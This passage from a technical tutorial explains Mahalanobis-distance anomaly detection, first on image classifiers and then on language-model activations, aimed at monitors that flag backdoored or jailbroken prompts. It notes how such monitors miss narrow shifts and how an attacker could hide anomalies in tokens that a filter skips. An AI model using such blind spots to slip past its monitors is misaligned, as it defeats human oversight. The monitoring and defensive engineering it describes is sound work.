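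Yet the score works in high dimensions. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's test on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the 503 lowest-variance directions were enough to match the full score, although they contribute little to classification. Normal images hardly vary in those directions, but house numbers vary more. Li and Li had earlier seen the same pattern with adversarial examples.

If the signal lies in directions that hardly help classification, class labels should not matter much. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by ignoring the labels and measuring distance with one overall mean and covariance. On the house numbers, the AUROC was 0.9392, the same as with class means. Adding both refinements gave 0.9910 without labels and 0.9914 with them. The two versions were also close in most of the other tests, so an engineer with unlabelled trusted data can build a useful detector for inputs of this kind.

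ODIN uses the class probabilities, so it should pick up information that the distance misses. Combining the two often helped. For the CIFAR-10 network tuned on house numbers, adding ODIN to the class-based distance raised AUROC on TinyImageNet from 0.878 to 0.983. But for the CIFAR-100 network, adding it to the label-free distance lowered AUROC from 0.851 to 0.700. For adversarial examples, the combination was less robust to unseen attacks, unsurprisingly, since those attacks manipulate the class probabilities directly.

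### Subtracting a background distance

House numbers look very different from the photographs in CIFAR-10, so they are easier to detect than outside images that have the same style as normal ones and differ only in what they depict. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied this harder case in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outside data. Both contain small photographs of subjects such as animals and vehicles, but their classes differ.

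The useful signal here was in the high-variance directions. The outside images lay farther out than normal ones along the top 120 directions but about equally far out along the rest, which added a large, variable amount to every score without helping to separate the two groups. Using only the top 76 directions raised AUROC from about 0.75 to 0.797. Class labels also mattered a lot, as the label-free distance that had done well on house numbers reached only 0.529.

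Ren and colleagues remove the unhelpful part by subtracting a second distance. They fit one background Gaussian to all the training activations, ignoring the labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

relative score = min over c of [(h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c)] − (h − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(h − μ₀)

In a direction where the classes do not differ, the class mean equals the overall mean and the two variances are the same, so the terms cancel. Where the classes do differ, the background variance is larger because it includes the gaps between class means, so most of the class distance remains after the subtraction. Up to a constant, the relative score is −2 times the log of the ratio of h's likelihood under the nearest class to its likelihood under the background.

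Their simulation shows how strong the effect can be. Two normal classes have means of −1 and 1 along the first of 1,024 coordinates, and outside inputs have means of −3 and 3. The standard deviation around each mean is 0.25 in every coordinate, and the other 1,023 coordinates have the same distribution for all inputs. A typical outside input is 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the squared distances of normal inputs average about 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so the two groups overlap. The expected AUROC is about 0.83, and the simulation gave 0.831. Subtracting the background distance cancels the contribution of the other 1,023 coordinates, leaving scores near 0 for normal inputs and around 56 for outside ones, and this raised the simulated AUROC to 1.

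Real networks gained less, as the table of AUROC values shows. ViT, BiT and CLIP are image models trained on large collections of other data. Fine-tuning means training them further on the normal images.

| Network | CIFAR-100 normal, CIFAR-10 outside: plain / relative | CIFAR-10 normal, CIFAR-100 outside: plain / relative |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | 0.749 / 0.810 | 0.885 / 0.897 |
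| ViT, no fine-tuning | 0.672 / 0.799 | 0.849 / 0.897 |
| BiT, no fine-tuning | 0.814 / 0.846 | 0.867 / 0.899 |
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 0.714 / 0.818 | 0.836 / 0.912 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 0.944 / 0.931 | 0.999 / 0.988 |
| BiT, fine-tuned | 0.814 / 0.846 | 0.946 / 0.949 |

The relative score helped every network that had not been fine-tuned. It slightly hurt the fine-tuned ViT, which already performed best with the plain score. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that do not distinguish the classes, leaving less for the background to cancel. The first pair of values for BiT is the same with and without fine-tuning, while the second pair differs considerably, so one of the identical pairs may be a copying error.

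The relative score was also steadier during training. On a benchmark of bacterial DNA, the plain score's AUROC peaked at 0.662 early on and fell to 0.531 by step 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with the accuracy. An engineer who uses the plain score should test the detector again after every round of training, even if the classifier has become more accurate.

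The method needs a background Gaussian that differs from the class Gaussians. If the trusted set has only one class, the two are identical and every relative score is zero, unless the background Gaussian is fitted to other data.

### Normalising the length of activations

The plain Mahalanobis score also performs very differently on networks with similar accuracy. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two models trained on ImageNet, SwinV2-B with 87.1% accuracy and a version of ViT with 84.5%. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, the plain score wrongly accepted 58.2% of the outside images in the NINCO benchmark when it used SwinV2-B, and 31.3% when it used the ViT.

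They traced the difference to the length of the activations. If the activations of a class followed a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, they would all have nearly the same length, because random variation in so many coordinates largely averages out. The lengths varied about as much as expected in the ViT, but far more in SwinV2-B, both within and between classes.

Differences in activation length between classes distort their shared covariance. Suppose two equally common classes have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 along some direction because the first has longer activations. Their shared variance is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125. An input 2 away from the mean of the tighter class is 4 standard deviations out for that class, but it adds only 4/2.125, or about 1.9, to the score. An ordinary member of the wider class, one standard deviation from its own mean, adds the same amount.

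In SwinV2-B, short activations got low scores and long ones got high scores, regardless of whether the image was normal. Many images from outside the training distribution had short activations, so the detector accepted them as normal. Müller and Hein confirmed the role of length by rescaling the activations of these images, which improved detection when they lengthened the activations and worsened it when they shortened them.

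Their repair, Mahalanobis++, divides each activation by its length before doing anything else:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

The engineer computes the class means and the shared covariance from these normalised activations, and normalises each new activation in the same way before scoring it. The normalisation has no settings to tune and needs no outside images.

After normalisation, the activations in SwinV2-B were closer to Gaussian and the class variances were more alike. Müller and Hein measured the difference in variances by averaging the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance over all directions. This average fell from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B, so the typical difference fell from about 51% to 35%. In the ViT, the average was 0.05 both before and after. False alarms also became less concentrated, with the wrongly rejected normal images at the 95% threshold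 coming from 728 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 634.

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models on five sets of outside images. The table gives the average share of outside images wrongly accepted at the 95% threshold, so lower is better. "Normalised" scores use ĥ instead of h.

| Model | Plain | Plain, normalised | Relative | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 30.6% |
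| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% | 37.9% | 32.7% |
| EVA02-L | 19.7% | 17.7% | 21.1% | 20.4% |
| ViT-B (augreg) | 25.7% | 28.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| ResNet50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Normalisation improved the plain score in 41 of the 44 models. The three exceptions were ResNet50 and two ViTs trained with "augreg", a combination of data augmentation and regularisation. The two ViTs already had regular activation lengths. ViM, the best method not based on the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 41.9%. On CIFAR-100, normalisation helped all eight networks tested, lowering the average from 52.5% to 44.1%.

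Normalisation also fixed some failures on artificial images. Earlier work had found that the plain score sometimes accepts such images, for example all-black or single-colour ones, which produce weak activations. In 17 tests of this kind, the plain score failed 5 with one model, 10 with another and 14 with a third. Mahalanobis++ passed all 17 with each model.

Normalisation discards the activation's length, so an input whose activation points in a normal direction but is ten times too long gets the same score as a normal one. Some earlier studies used length to detect outside images because their activations tend to be shorter, but Müller and Hein found that this does not hold for models in general. Before deciding whether to normalise, an engineer can plot the activation lengths for each class of the trusted set. If the lengths hardly vary, normalisation has little to correct.

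### The best layer depends on the anomaly

Both repairs are usually applied to the last layer before the output, which has become the standard place to measure the distance. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this choice on chest X-rays. They trained networks to recognise a medical condition and computed a Mahalanobis score after every operation, including each convolution and activation function. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they used a separate covariance for each class.

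In the first experiment, a grey square or a white ring was added to normal scans. The square was easiest to detect in earlier layers and the ring at a different depth. Tuning the layer weights to detect one shape made the weighted sum worse at detecting the other, and no set of weights was best for both.

They then tested real differences between scans. In one test, the training scans showed no medical devices and the outside scans showed pacemakers. In the other, the training scans came from men and the outside scans from women. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet18 and VGG16 networks.

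| Score | Pacemakers: ResNet18 / VGG16 | Women's scans: ResNet18 / VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.584 / 0.583 | 0.570 / 0.566 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.571 / 0.558 | 0.556 / 0.552 |
| Mahalanobis, equal sum of layers | 0.645 / 0.660 | 0.643 / 0.630 |
| The same sum without the last layer | 0.714 / 0.674 | 0.703 / 0.667 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 / 0.764 | 0.722 / 0.763 |

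The last layer was only slightly better than chance, and removing it from the sum improved the result every time. This is plausible because the network learned to recognise a disease, and representing a pacemaker in the last layer would do little to help with that. The best single layer did better still, but Anthony and Kamnitsas could identify it only because they knew what the anomaly was. In ResNet18, the best layer was the 51st operation for pacemakers and the 44th for women's scans.

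Their alternative is to divide the network into four parts and run a detector on each. Within each part, they sum the layers' scores after subtracting each layer's average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no layer dominates. The system raises an alarm if any of the four detectors does. On the two real tests together, this reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on normal and outside scans) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a weighted sum with tuned weights.

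That figure is an upper bound, because the researchers set the four thresholds using the same anomalies they tested on. Several detectors also produce more false alarms than one. If each rejects 5% of normal inputs, the four together could reject up to 20%, so each threshold has to be stricter. Even so, using a few detectors at different depths is sensible when nobody knows what the anomalies will look like, since a detector at a single layer can almost completely fail to pick up an obvious anomaly.

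### Results in recent image benchmarks

The repaired score is still a standard point of comparison. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), which scores the path an input takes through the layers, uses Mahalanobis++ as a reference and follows its test protocol. *MahaVar* (2026) adds another variant, based on how much an input's distances to the different classes vary. MDSEns, which combines Mahalanobis scores from several layers, has a less settled reputation. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) advises caution about its results on OpenMIBOOD, a medical-imaging benchmark.

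*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) provides a harder test, taking its outside images from ImageNet's own validation set. It compared 21 detectors on eight image models. A Mahalanobis score was best for six of them, always either Mahalanobis++ or the relative score with normalised activations. But the margins over the next detector were small, at 2.1 percentage points for ResNet50 and 2.8 for the much larger DINOv3-7B.

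Even the best combination, DINOv3-7B with the normalised relative score, accepted 64.4% of the outside images at the 95% threshold, and the best detector for ResNet50 accepted 80.2%. In Müller and Hein's tests, the normalised plain score accepted an average of 34.9% across 44 models, most of them much smaller than DINOv3-7B. Anyone relying on a published detection rate therefore needs to check how closely that benchmark's outside images resemble its normal ones.

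## Fitting the score to a language model and setting the threshold

An image classifier gives one activation per picture at its last layer, and its classes provide natural means to measure from. A language model produces an activation for every token at every layer and usually has no classes, so the detector measures from one overall mean. Each activation may have thousands of coordinates, while the engineer may have only a few hundred trusted prompts. Building a detector takes six steps:

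1. Collect trusted prompts, and divide them into one set for fitting, one for the threshold and one for the final check.
2. Choose which tokens and layers to read.
3. Fit a mean and a covariance for each layer.
4. Combine the layers into one score.
5. Set the threshold on prompts that played no part in the fit.
6. Check the detector on fresh normal prompts and on planted anomalies.

### Collecting trusted prompts

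The trusted prompts have to resemble the traffic the detector will see. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* describes a detector called LCF, which needs only 200 clean examples. But examples from a general instruction-following dataset did not work as a reference for emails or for questions about code, so each use needed its own set of clean examples.

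If 200 prompts have 200 tokens each, reading every token gives 40,000 activations. But tokens in the same prompt share a topic and a style, so the estimate of how activations vary between topics still rests on 200 examples. The engineer should therefore split the data by prompt rather than by token. Otherwise, tokens from the same prompt end up in both the fitting set and the threshold set, and the measured false-alarm rate is lower than the rate in use.

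### Choosing tokens and layers

The simplest choice is to score the activation at the last token of the prompt. LCF does this, so it can block a response before the model writes anything. Chat prompts usually end with the same formatting tokens, which makes their last activations easy to compare. However, an odd passage in the middle of a long prompt affects the score only if the model carries some information about it to the last position.

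Another option is to average the last layer's activations over all the generated tokens, as suggested in *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a toolkit for estimating how reliable a language model's answers are. As with code models, averaging dilutes an anomaly that affects only a few tokens. Opposite deviations can also cancel. If half the tokens move 3 standard deviations one way and the other half move 3 the opposite way, the average activation does not move.

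*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this cancellation by computing a distance for each generated token and averaging the distances. In the example, each token's squared distance rises by 9, so the average does too.

Taking the largest token distance detects short anomalies better than taking the average. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this for models that control robots, with a separate mean and covariance for each token position. Separate statistics work when the output always has the same number of positions, but in ordinary text position 50 has no fixed role. A longer prompt also has more chances to contain one extreme token. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 99% of normal 500-token prompts would trigger at least one. The threshold therefore has to apply to the largest score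 in a whole prompt, and the engineer should check false alarms separately for short and long prompts.

As with the chest X-rays, no layer is best for every anomaly, so using several is safer. In the LCF study, which tested 14 backdoor attacks on each of four language models, the best single layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 45. Jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) stood out most in the first few layers, while instructions hidden in a document stood out in the middle layers.

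### When there are fewer examples than dimensions

The Mahalanobis score uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. With n examples in d dimensions, the centred activations span at most n − 1 directions. If n is no larger than d, they have zero variance in at least one direction, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates per layer, so its covariance matrix at a layer can't be inverted with 4,096 or fewer examples.

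Software often handles this with the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the variances that are not zero and ignores the other directions. The calculation then runs without an error, but Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove that it gives every fitting example the same squared distance from the mean:

(n − 1)²/n

This holds for any data in general position, which rules out redundancies such as exact copies. The formula assumes a covariance that divides by n − 1, as most software does. Dividing by n makes each score n − 1 instead. With 200 examples, the formula gives each a score of 198, including any that are badly corrupted. The reason is easiest to see with three points in a plane, where whitening stretches any triangle until it is equilateral, so all three corners are equally far from the centre.

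The scores of the fitting examples therefore give no information about where to set the threshold. New normal inputs can score much lower or much higher than the fitting examples. The table shows the average squared distance for Gaussian activations in 4,096 dimensions, calculated from standard formulas. The first two rows also assume equal variance in every direction.

| Trusted examples | Fitting examples | New normal inputs |
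|---|---|---|
| 200 | 198 | about 10 |
| 4,000 | 3,998 | about 167,000 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | about 8,200 |
| 40,960 | 4,096 | about 4,550 |

With 200 examples, new inputs score low because most of their deviation lies in directions the pseudo-inverse ignores. A threshold just above 198 would almost never raise an alarm. With 4,000 examples, the fit includes directions whose variance it badly underestimates, and dividing by those tiny variances inflates every new score. Even with twice as many examples as dimensions, when the covariance has an inverse, new normal inputs score twice as high as those used for fitting. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) makes the more general point that when the dimension grows along with the number of examples, the sample covariance does not converge to the true one, and the ordinary distance may no longer be the best choice.

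Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how the covariance estimate affects a real detector. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text encoder with 768-dimensional activations, to sort chatbot requests by intent, using five examples of each intent. They then used the class-based Mahalanobis score to detect requests outside those intents. AUROC was 0.85 when they estimated the covariance from the same 60 examples, and 0.99 when they estimated it from about 30,000 examples without changing the network. The activations therefore already separated the two kinds of request, and the poor covariance estimate had lowered the AUROC. Most of the improvement came by 400 examples, still fewer than the 768 dimensions.

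### Shrinkage, truncation and a diagonal covariance

When collecting more data is not possible, the engineer has to simplify the covariance. There are three common ways to do this.

Shrinkage mixes the sample covariance with a round one that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + α · (tr(Σ)/d) · I

Here tr(Σ)/d is the average variance over the d directions, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the mixture. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists. The Ledoit-Wolf method calculates the α that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, so α needs no tuning.

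Truncation computes the distance using only the top k principal components, the directions of largest variance. LM-Polygraph includes a version that adds a robust covariance estimate. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, combines truncation with shrinkage.

The third option is a diagonal covariance, which ignores correlations and which LCF uses at every layer.

The two-coordinate example from the start shows what each simplification can lose. The normal activations have standard deviations of 2 along the cloud and 0.1 across it, and the point (0, 0.5) is the unusual one.

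| Covariance | Score of (4, 0) | Score of (0, 0.5) | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 25 | Nothing, given enough data |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.2 | Contrast in the quietest directions |
| Top component only | 4 | 0 | Everything outside the kept directions |
| Diagonal | 8.0 | 0.12 | Correlations between coordinates |

All three simplifications give the ordinary point a higher anomaly score than the unusual one. The example is extreme because the low-variance direction has only 1/400 of the variance of the other, and because it assumes the full covariance is known exactly. With little data, the estimated full covariance is mostly noise in the low-variance directions, so discarding detail there does less harm.

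Talur and colleagues compared the options on four datasets. The table shows AUROC. The two kinds of shrinkage, a fixed α of 0.1 and Ledoit-Wolf, gave the same results to two decimal places.

| Dataset | Examples used for the covariance | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad intents | 15 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
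| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With a few dozen examples, shrinkage and the diagonal are both far better than the pseudo-inverse. They performed almost equally well, so the correlations that the diagonal ignores were of little use here. However, this test used a small encoder and requests on unfamiliar topics, and the result could differ for an anomaly that breaks a correlation. For a new language model, Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage is a reasonable default, and comparing it with the diagonal takes little computation. If the diagonal does just as well on planted anomalies, shrinkage isn't worth the extra computation.

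Truncation is riskier on its own because it discards the low-variance directions, where Kamoi and Kobayashi found much of the signal for house numbers. An engineer who truncates can use the squared length of the discarded part as an extra score. This score would still detect the unusual point in the two-coordinate example.

### How a clear shift gets lost among 4,096 directions

The Mahalanobis distance can miss a large change even when the covariance is exact. For Gaussian activations in d dimensions, the squared distance is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance for normal inputs therefore has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.5.

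Suppose an anomaly moves the activation by 5 standard deviations along one direction. This adds 5² = 25 to the squared distance on average, which is just over a quarter of the score's standard deviation on normal inputs. The AUROC is therefore only about 0.58, and a threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs catches about 2% of these anomalies.

Projecting onto the affected direction would reveal the shift, because normal inputs have a standard deviation of 1 there and the anomalies sit around 5. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the squared projection would catch about 99% of the anomalies. Ordinary variation in the other 4,095 directions hides the shift in the total score.

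A shift along one direction has to be about 14.6 standard deviations to be caught half the time at a 1% false alarm rate. Reducing the number of dimensions helps if the reduction keeps that direction. With 64 dimensions, the score of normal inputs has a standard deviation of only 11.3, and the detector catches nearly 40% of shifts of 5 standard deviations.

The distance detects an anomaly much better when it spreads over many directions. If each of 1,000 directions shifts by half a standard deviation, the change would be hard to see in any one of them, but together the shifts add 250 to the score, almost three times its normal variation. The full distance therefore suits broad changes in how the model represents a text. An engineer who expects a narrow change needs to find its direction, and offline detection with the QUE score can sometimes do this.

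### A few huge coordinates can take over the covariance

In many language models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, but the calculations so far assume that none are. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that these values, called massive activations, are hundreds or thousands of times the size of a typical activation. They appear to help the model direct its attention.

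Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive activations occur only in the middle layers, in a few coordinates and for a few tokens, and that the affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed proportions. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, layers 4 and 5 add the huge values and the last two layers cancel them. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), the affected tokens are usually the first word, punctuation, or words with little meaning such as "and" or "of". *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a related effect in which certain coordinates are large at every token position and most extreme at the first.

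The huge coordinates rise together, so they add variance along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the middle layers of ten language models and found that the top principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

Massive activations can make the spectral score useless. The top singular vector aligns with them, so first tokens and punctuation get the highest scores regardless of the text's content. Suppose the top direction has 99% of the variance in 4,096 dimensions, and 1% of the examples are poisoned. The poisoned examples would determine the top direction only if their distance from the clean examples were about 6,400 times the typical standard deviation in the other directions.

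The Mahalanobis distance is less affected, because whitening divides out the extra variance. If 0.8% of tokens have the huge value, each of them gets about 124 extra points from that direction, while the other tokens get almost none. That is enough to cause some false alarms on punctuation. An ordinary token could also move a long way along that direction without changing its score much, because the variance it is divided by is so large.

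Shrinkage makes the problem worse because it uses the average variance. If one direction has 99% of the variance, the average is about 100 times the typical variance of the others. With α = 0.1, shrinkage adds about 10 times that typical variance to every direction. In units of the typical variance, a typical direction ends up with a variance of 10.9, and one that started with a hundredth of that variance ends up with 10.0. The detector weights them almost equally, so whitening has almost no effect outside the top direction.

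Smaller corrections can have the same result. Delisle and Tan stabilized their whitening by adding 0.0001 times the top variance to the variance of every direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that amount is about 300 times the average variance of the remaining directions. A diagonal covariance avoids this because a huge variance in one coordinate doesn't affect the divisor of any other.

Averaging activations over tokens can make the score depend largely on prompt length. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If one token has a coordinate of 8,000 and the others are near zero, the average is about 80 in a 100-token prompt and about 40 in a 200-token prompt.

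Leaving out the first token is often the first repair to try. In Delisle and Tan's tests, this lowered the top component's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the share was still 99.7% because other tokens also had massive activations.

Removing tokens with very long activations is a more general repair. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose activations were more than five times the median length, which lowered the top component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The right cutoff depends on the layer. In a later layer, a cutoff of five times the median lowered the share from 75% to 8%, but a cutoff of 20 times removed no tokens.

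The engineer has to apply the same filter to new inputs, because any activations with large norms that remain would get very large distances under a covariance fitted without them. An attacker could also try to hide an anomaly in the tokens the filter skips, so it is worth recording how many tokens the filter removes from each prompt and flagging unusual counts.

Models differ enough that the engineer should measure the one being used. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports values of only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B, although Delisle and Tan found a dominant direction in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. This is probably because the huge values in these models occur mainly at the first token, which a study of individual words may not include. Training also matters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that lacked the usual outliers because it was trained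 with a different algorithm.

Text length also changes the result. In Pythia-160M, the top component accounted for 88% of the variance when Delisle and Tan cut the text into 128-token pieces, and 33% when they used 2,049-token pieces. First tokens make up a larger share of short pieces, so the trusted prompts should have similar lengths to the real traffic.

### Combining the layers

After fitting each layer, the engineer has one distance per layer for every input. *TrustMix* (2026) takes a plain average of these distances and reports that, in deeper networks, it gives a better signal than the last layer alone. Standardising each layer's distances first, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did, keeps the most variable layer from dominating the average. Lee and colleagues' learned weights are less suitable here because fitting them requires examples of anomalies.

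For each layer, LCF takes the difference between that layer's activation and the next one's, and computes a distance from this difference using a diagonal covariance. It then standardises the distances, giving 28 to 48 numbers per prompt, depending on the model. It treats these numbers as a new activation and computes a Mahalanobis distance from them, using Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. This accounts for how the layers' scores normally vary together. If two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9, a prompt that is 2 standard deviations high in both gets a squared distance of 4.2, while one that is 2 high in the first and 2 low in the second gets 80.

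Using differences between layers probably also helps with massive activations. These stay almost constant through the middle layers, so subtraction should remove most of them there, though not in the layers that create or cancel them.

Combining layers can also weaken a signal that only one layer contains. In one LCF test, a single late layer separated backdoored prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.989, yet the combined detector missed 10% of the attacks. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, the combined score usually beat the average single layer, but the best single layer sometimes beat the combined score. The engineer can't identify the best layer in advance, so the combined score is the safer choice.

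### Setting the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate

The threshold should come from the scores of trusted prompts held out from the fit. A threshold computed from the formula for Gaussian data can be far too low. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives a threshold of about 4,310 for flagging 1% of normal inputs. But with a covariance estimated from 8,192 examples, new normal inputs score about 8,200 on average, so this threshold would flag nearly all of them. Real activations are also not exactly Gaussian.

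If there are m such prompts, the engineer sorts their scores and puts the threshold at the k-th highest. A new normal input from the same source then has a probability of k/(m + 1) of scoring above it. With 999 prompts, the tenth-highest score gives an expected false-alarm rate of 1%. The rate for any one detector will differ from this because the prompts are a random sample:

| Held-out prompts | Threshold for a 1% target | Likely true false-alarm rate (90% range) |
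|---|---|---|
| 200 | Second-highest score | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| 999 | Tenth-highest score | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100th-highest score | 0.8% to 1.2% |

When trusted prompts are scarce, the engineer can leave out one at a time, refit the detector on the rest and score the one left out. LCF does this with its 200 examples and a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The actual rates were higher, averaging 12.5% to 15.7% in the backdoor tests and 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests.

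The LCF study attributes the excess to random variation in a sample of 200, but random variation should sometimes produce rates below the target, and these averages were all above it. Another likely cause is that when LCF leaves out an example, it refits only the last step, which combines the layers. Each coordinate's mean and standard deviation still come from all 200 examples, including the one left out. With 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, this alone would make new inputs score about 80 points higher on average than the fitting examples, which is close to the score's standard deviation of 90.5. Refitting every step or holding out a separate set of prompts avoids the problem.

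AUROC cannot replace setting a threshold, because it averages over all thresholds, most of which are useless in practice. Talur and colleagues' detector with 60 examples had an AUROC of 0.85, but it missed 75% of unfamiliar requests at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal ones. An evaluation should therefore report the share of anomalies caught at the false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate.

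The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how rare anomalies are. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, ten of which are anomalous, and the detector catches half of the anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises about 10,000 false alarms and five true ones, so reviewers would check about 2,000 alarms for each real anomaly they find. AUROC doesn't reflect this burden because it doesn't depend on how common anomalies are.

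For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 5 in a million while the detector still caught five of the ten anomalies. Setting such a threshold would take at least 200,000 held-out prompts, because with fewer, even a threshold at their highest score would give too high a rate. It is more realistic to use the detector as a first filter that sends the highest-scoring 1% of inputs to a slower, more accurate check. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers can instead send them each day's highest-scoring inputs.

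### Checking the detector

The last set of trusted prompts gives an independent measure of the false-alarm rate. To test sensitivity, the engineer can add known shifts to these prompts' activations, such as 5 standard deviations along one direction or half a standard deviation along each of 1,000 directions, and count how many the detector flags. This checks the arithmetic and shows how large a shift must be for the detector to flag it. Real anomalies may move activations differently, so the engineer should also test examples of the behaviour the detector is meant to catch.

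These are the most common faults and their symptoms:

| Symptom | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All the fitting examples have the same score | No more examples than dimensions, with a pseudo-inverse | Use shrinkage or a diagonal covariance, or collect more data |
| New normal prompts score much higher than the fitting ones | Too few examples for the number of dimensions | Simplify the covariance and set the threshold on held-out prompts |
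| The highest spectral scores all belong to first tokens or punctuation | Massive activations | Leave out the first token and filter very long activations |
| Scores rank inputs almost exactly as ordinary distance does | Massive activations have inflated the shrinkage term | Filter first, then shrink |
| Scores rise or fall steadily with prompt length | The average includes a massive activation, or the score is a maximum over tokens | Filter the tokens, or set thresholds by length |
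| Squared distances are negative, or change a lot between runs | Rounding errors in the quietest directions | Compute the covariance in 64-bit arithmetic and add a little shrinkage |
| The detector misses a planted shift that a single projection shows clearly | Dilution over too many directions | Use fewer dimensions, or score a batch offline |
| False alarms are on target at first and then increase | The traffic has moved away from the trusted prompts | Collect new trusted prompts and refit |

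## Flagging unfamiliar text, and why that is not the same as detecting unusual computation

Researchers have mostly used the Mahalanobis score on text to recognise inputs from outside a model's usual subject matter, and it works well when that subject matter is narrow. These results are weak evidence that the score can detect unusual computation, because a model can process unfamiliar text in its ordinary way and familiar text in an abnormal way.

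### Requests that a chatbot does not support

Many chatbots sort each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking the weather or sending a text message, and should decline anything else. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) compared ways to recognise requests outside the list. They fine-tuned text encoders on the supported requests from three datasets, then scored new requests by squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest intent.

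The table compares this score with the highest softmax probability. Both use RoBERTa, and the results are averages over ten runs. The last two columns give the share of unsupported requests that the chatbot would accept if its threshold were set to accept 95% of supported ones.

| Dataset | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Wrongly accepted, softmax | Wrongly accepted, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
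| CLINC150 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| ROSTD | 0.993 | 0.998 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| SNIPS | 0.953 | 0.976 | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The score worked because of how fine-tuning had arranged the activations. The mean activations of the 150 CLINC150 intents were nearly at right angles and almost equally long, and most requests lay close to the mean of their own intent. Supported requests therefore varied mainly along about 150 directions, and unsupported ones stood out in the remaining directions, as images of house numbers had in Kamoi and Kobayashi's image classifier. This pattern did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, or in an older convolutional network trained on the same task. With the older network, the Mahalanobis score did worse than softmax on SNIPS (0.871 against 0.937).

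Measuring distance from one overall mean instead of one mean per intent made little difference. This is encouraging for language models, which have no intent labels, although in this experiment fine-tuning on those labels had already shaped the activations.

The remaining mistakes often involved requests close to a supported intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Training had probably never required the encoder to distinguish sending a message from reading one. A few of the worst errors were labeling mistakes in the dataset, such as a request for today's weather forecast that CLINC150 marks as unsupported even though it has a weather intent.

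### Summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) scored both the inputs and the outputs of text-generating models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. One of these models was PEGASUS, fine-tuned to write short summaries of BBC news articles. They averaged its encoder activations over the input tokens and its decoder activations over the output tokens, then used 10,000 examples to fit a separate mean and covariance to each set of averages.

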